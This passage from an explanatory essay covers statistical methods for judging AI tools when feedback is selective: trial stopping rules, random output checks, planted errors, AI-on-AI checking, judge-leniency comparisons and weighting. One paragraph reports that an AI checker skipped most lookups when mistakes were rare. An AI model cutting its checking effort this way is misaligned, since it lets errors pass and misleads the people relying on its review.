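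| 20 | 1% | 11% | 6% |

A longer trial helps her most with the bad tool. She will still often drop a tool that is only slightly better than her old method, but she loses less by doing so.

Fixing the number of tries removes the bias that Denrell found in theory. But he also points out that completing them all isn't sensible if the first few show that an option is much worse than the alternatives. She can avoid some of this waste by stopping once the remaining tries can't change her decision. After a fifth failure, for example, the tool can no longer reach six successes in ten. But stopping then makes her average too low in expectation, so she shouldn't report it as the tool's success rate.

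A trial only gives a user evidence about the model she tested. If the company replaces it, she needs to test again, and she is more likely to do so if she has set a date for retesting or follows the company's announcements. She can save time by reusing old tasks whose right answers she knows. She should judge the new model by its own results. If the old model succeeded on 5 of 10 tasks and the new one on 8 of 10, combining the results gives 65%, which understates the new model's 80% success rate.

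Frequent retests will sometimes make a bad tool look good. A tool that stays at 40% has about a 52% chance of passing at least one of four ten-task trials. If she starts using it, she will discover the mistake, provided she notices its failures. But if she wrongly drops a good tool, she can discover that only by retesting it again.

### Running the AI alongside the old method

Testing the AI by relying on it is risky when failures do harm. A user can instead do a task in her usual way, have the AI do it too, and record which result was better. If the AI fails, she loses only the time spent running it and comparing the results. If she does this for one task in five, she will have ten comparisons after 50 tasks.

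A recruiter can record the AI's recommendation about every applicant, including those where she overrules it. If she writes down her own opinion first, the AI can't influence it. When she hires someone the AI advised against, his performance will help show which of them was right. When she rejects someone the AI recommended, she has no outcome to compare with the recommendation. The method works better for forecasts of things like river levels, because people can observe the level whichever forecast they believed.

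Full feedback corrected the imbalance in players' judgments in BeanFest, but that game involved no AI. People who forecast a river's level returned to an algorithm while they kept seeing its forecasts, but the experiment had no comparison group without access to them. Even a complete log may not be enough, because the rock-paper-scissors players often disregarded results they could see. Someone should also add up the logged results on a fixed date.

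### Learning from other users

Colleagues can supply some of the missing experience, and their counts of tries and successes are more useful than their success rates. In the earlier example, some users stopped after one failure and the rest tried the tool twice. Their individual success rates averaged 72%, below the tool's true 80%. If 100 such users report their counts instead, the totals will average 180 tries and 144 successes, which is exactly 80%.

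The average of users' opinions of an AI tool is too low because someone who tried it once counts as much as someone who tried it twice. Pooling the results of every try corrects this, as long as the people who gave up also report their results and everyone's tasks are similar. A firm could learn more from a shared tally of results than from asking its staff whether they like the tool.

Another problem with public ratings is that items with high averages tend to attract more additional ratings than items with low averages. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Le Mens et al., 2018) reports this pattern in more than 80 million online ratings. Simulations in the paper showed that the pattern makes average ratings too low, especially for items with few ratings, and puts such items in the wrong order. An experiment and large sets of real ratings were consistent with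 these predictions.

A new AI tool with six ratings and a poor average may well be better than it looks. Someone who avoids it because of those ratings is relying on a sample biased in the same way her own experience would have been.

### Checking a random sample

To learn the error rate of output that she has already accepted, a user can number the outputs, pick some at random and check them carefully. If a share e of outputs contain an error and her checks find every error, the chance that n checks find none is about:

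(1 − e)^n

With 60 checks, this chance falls to 5% when e is 4.9%. So if 60 random checks find no errors, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%, the 95% upper bound. For samples larger than 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend approximating this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases. They wrote it for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have no complications because they had not seen any yet.

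After 60 clean checks, an error rate much higher than 5% is unlikely, but the true rate could be far lower, since an AI that never makes mistakes would also pass all 60. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need 300 clean checks. If she finds one error in 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

If each check takes six minutes, 60 checks take six hours, so they make sense only for someone who will use the tool a lot. The result applies only to the kind of work sampled and the model that produced it.

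Checking only the outputs that look suspicious catches more errors per hour but doesn't reveal the overall error rate. Suppose a user checks the 100 of 1,000 outputs that look suspicious and finds 30 errors. The error rate among these 100 is 30%, probably much higher than among the rest. Dividing 30 by 1,000 gives 3%, but that is the overall rate only if the other 900 outputs contain no errors. They could contain anywhere from 0 to 900, so the overall rate could be between 3% and 93%.

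She can keep her suspicious pile and add a random sample of the other 900 outputs. If she samples 60 and finds no errors, probably at most about 5% of the 900, or 45 outputs, contain errors. The overall error rate is then probably between 3% and 7.5%.

The same problem arises when people check only what software flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI flagged 316 possible mistakes in published AI papers, and people checked each one. The checks showed how many flags were right, but not how many mistakes the AI had missed. To measure that, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers and counted how many the AI found.

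*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raises the number to 25. Even when the AI flags every error it could detect, adding ordinary reviews raises the number from 21 to 27, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error.

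### Planted errors

The 60-check calculation assumes that checks find every error. If they find only half, the upper bound doubles to about 10%. A user can measure what her checks miss by having a colleague plant errors in some outputs, list them and count how many she catches.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with people who used an AI. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about these changes.

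The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. These false alarms matter if someone wants to work out the AI's error rate from how often people object to it. If people object to a share d of wrong outputs and a share f of correct ones, and to a share r of all outputs, the error rate is:

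e = (r − f) / (d − f)

With d = 44% and f = 10%, if an expert objects to 20% of scores, the AI is probably wrong 29% of the time. If she objects to 12%, the estimate falls to about 6%. These estimates are unreliable because a small change in the rate of false alarms changes them a lot. Investigating each objection and counting only the real errors is better, and the formula then becomes r/d.

She also needs enough planted errors to estimate her catch rate precisely. If she catches 10 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. Given that range, if she finds real errors in 5% of outputs, the true error rate could be between about 7% and 18%. Chance in which outputs she checked adds further uncertainty.

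Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because Dong and colleagues discarded any planted errors that people could not verify from the video. In a video about cell division, the narrator put DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and only the AI detected the mistake. The 44% catch rate may therefore be too high for errors that require specialist knowledge. The study also did not test whether learning this figure makes people check more.

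### Using another AI to check

People could have a second AI do the checking, and planted errors can test that too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI to check whether a summary has left something out. Litvak did not measure false alarms and notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

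An AI may also skip checks when it expects few errors, as people do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI check drafts of company figures, some with a planted mistake. The AI knew how common mistakes were and could look up the correct figures. When 2% of drafts contained a mistake, it made no lookups about three-quarters of the time. When it made nine lookups, it caught every planted mistake. So a company that uses one AI to check another should specify how many items the checker must check, rather than let it decide.

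### Following up rejected cases

The most direct way to learn how rejected applicants would have performed is to accept some of them at random, since checking can't reveal it. Suppose the employer who hired 20 of 100 applicants, 16 of whom did well, also hires 8 of the other 80 at random, and 4 of them do well. Each of the 8 represents ten rejected applicants, so she would estimate that 40 of the 80 were good. Adding the 16 gives an estimated base rate of 56 in 100, or 56%, well below her hit rate of 80%.

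She made 4 bad hires to learn this, and 8 people are too few for a precise estimate. The share of good applicants among the 80 could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. A large lender could learn much more by granting a small share of the loans it would normally refuse, and it could limit its losses by keeping those loans small.

Accepting rejected cases just to learn their outcomes would be unethical in some fields. A hospital can't remove tissue from people who seem healthy just to test its software, and a court can't jail people at random. Decision-makers can sometimes learn how a rejected case turned out without accepting it. A fund can follow the companies it turned down, and a hospital can look up whether patients it sent home later became ill. The results may be incomplete or misleading, because some patients move away and a company may have failed only because it didn't get the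 money.

An experiment can also vary who gets the advice instead of who gets the treatment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a risk score for judges this way. If judges see the score in some cases and not in others, researchers can learn whether it changes decisions without telling judges whom to release. But researchers still don't see what the detained defendants would have done if released.

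### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to compare an algorithm with judges who decide on bail, even though nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have returned to court. The method, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more people than others.

Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them fail to return. The strict judge releases 60, and 9 of them fail to return. To test an algorithm, researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released and remove the 30 that the algorithm rates riskiest. If 6 of the remaining 60 fail to return, the algorithm does better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

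This comparison requires that judges get comparable defendants, which random assignment ensures, and that some judges are more lenient than others. It can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge. Nobody knows what the 10 people whom even that judge detained would have done if released, so the comparison is reliable only if the algorithm would have detained most of them too.

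Researchers can use the same two judges to estimate how many of the 100 defendants would fail to return if all were released, but the estimate depends heavily on what they assume.

| Method | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 10 unknown defendants as all returning, then as all failing to return | 18 to 28 | Both judges get comparable defendants |
| Extend the trend from the strict judge (15% of those released) through the lenient one (20%) to a judge who releases everyone | About 22 | The trend continues in a straight line |
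| Divide the extra failures by the extra releases (9/30) | 30 | The 30 extra people are typical of all defendants |

The last estimate is impossible, because at most 28 people could fail to return. The formula goes wrong here because the people whom only a lenient judge releases are riskier than most. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives a general version of the formula and proves exactly when it works. Roughly, no unrecorded factor can affect both how differently the judges treat a defendant and how likely he is to fail. The paper describes this kind of assumption as too strong for many uses and derives ranges, like the one in the first row, for cases where the assumption is false.

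Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extended trends across judges to study what happens when judges overrule an algorithm. They used records from a large American city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding on bail. For each judge, they compared the rate of misconduct, such as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime, with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

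In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make good use of information it didn't have, and they reacted less when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

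A judge can't get this evidence from her own cases, but a court could compare many judges to find out which should overrule the algorithm more often and which less often. The estimates assume that the trends extend reliably to people whom most judges detained, and that the judges were all trying to prevent the same kinds of misconduct.

The results may not carry over to other algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one simulation in which following an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, and a comparison in which a widely used risk score's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made without it.

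### Weighting the cases that were seen

If only one person or one rule made the decisions, researchers can instead give more weight to cases that were unlikely to be accepted. Suppose half of a lender's 1,000 applicants have a steady income, and the lender accepts 80% of those applicants and 10% of the others.

| | Applicants | Loans | Repaid | Weight of each loan | Estimated repayments if all had got loans |
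|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 500 | 400 | 360 | 1.25 | 450 |
| No steady income | 500 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The lender sees 390 of 450 loans repaid, or 87%. Weighting each borrower by 1 divided by their chance of getting a loan makes the 50 borrowers without a steady income represent all 500 such applicants. The weighted estimate is that 750 of all 1,000 applicants would repay, or 75%.

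This is correct only if the 50 are typical of the 500. If a loan officer chose them for making a good impression in an interview, and that impression predicted repayment, 75% is too high. The records must therefore include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of a loan. If the lender had refused everyone without a steady income, there would be no borrowers from that group to weight.

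*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this last condition often fails because the people who made the decisions were trying to predict the same outcome. If they all expect a certain kind of applicant to default, almost no applicants of that kind will get a loan. If 1 in 100 gets one, that borrower will represent all 100, so the estimate will depend heavily on luck. A lender that grants some loans at random meets both conditions for the applicants it includes in the randomization, because it knows each applicant's chance of getting a loan.

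In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use weighting to study whether an algorithm could be fairer without being less accurate. When both conditions hold, they can estimate the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy. Otherwise, they can generally find only a range of possibilities. They show that in some cases this range is enough to construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of the groups they compare, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

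### When nobody can recover the outcome

After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), medical researchers very commonly assume that such decisions were correct and record that the patient would not have recovered. Constructivist coding does the same thing in memory. An AI trained on these records can learn the doctors' mistakes, and if doctors then withdraw life support because of its predictions, the resulting deaths will seem to confirm those predictions.

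Statistical corrections are also hard to justify here. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out that whether researchers see the outcome depends on the same kind of judgment the AI is supposed to support. It may also depend on things a doctor noticed but never wrote down, which weighting cannot account for.

Researchers can also ask several experts how such patients would have fared with continued treatment. Disagreement at least shows that the case is uncertain. When the experts agree, some methods treat their shared opinion as if it were the outcome, which is reasonable if they have seen similar patients who stayed on life support. But if they have always withdrawn it from such patients, their agreement may only show that they all learned the same untested rule.
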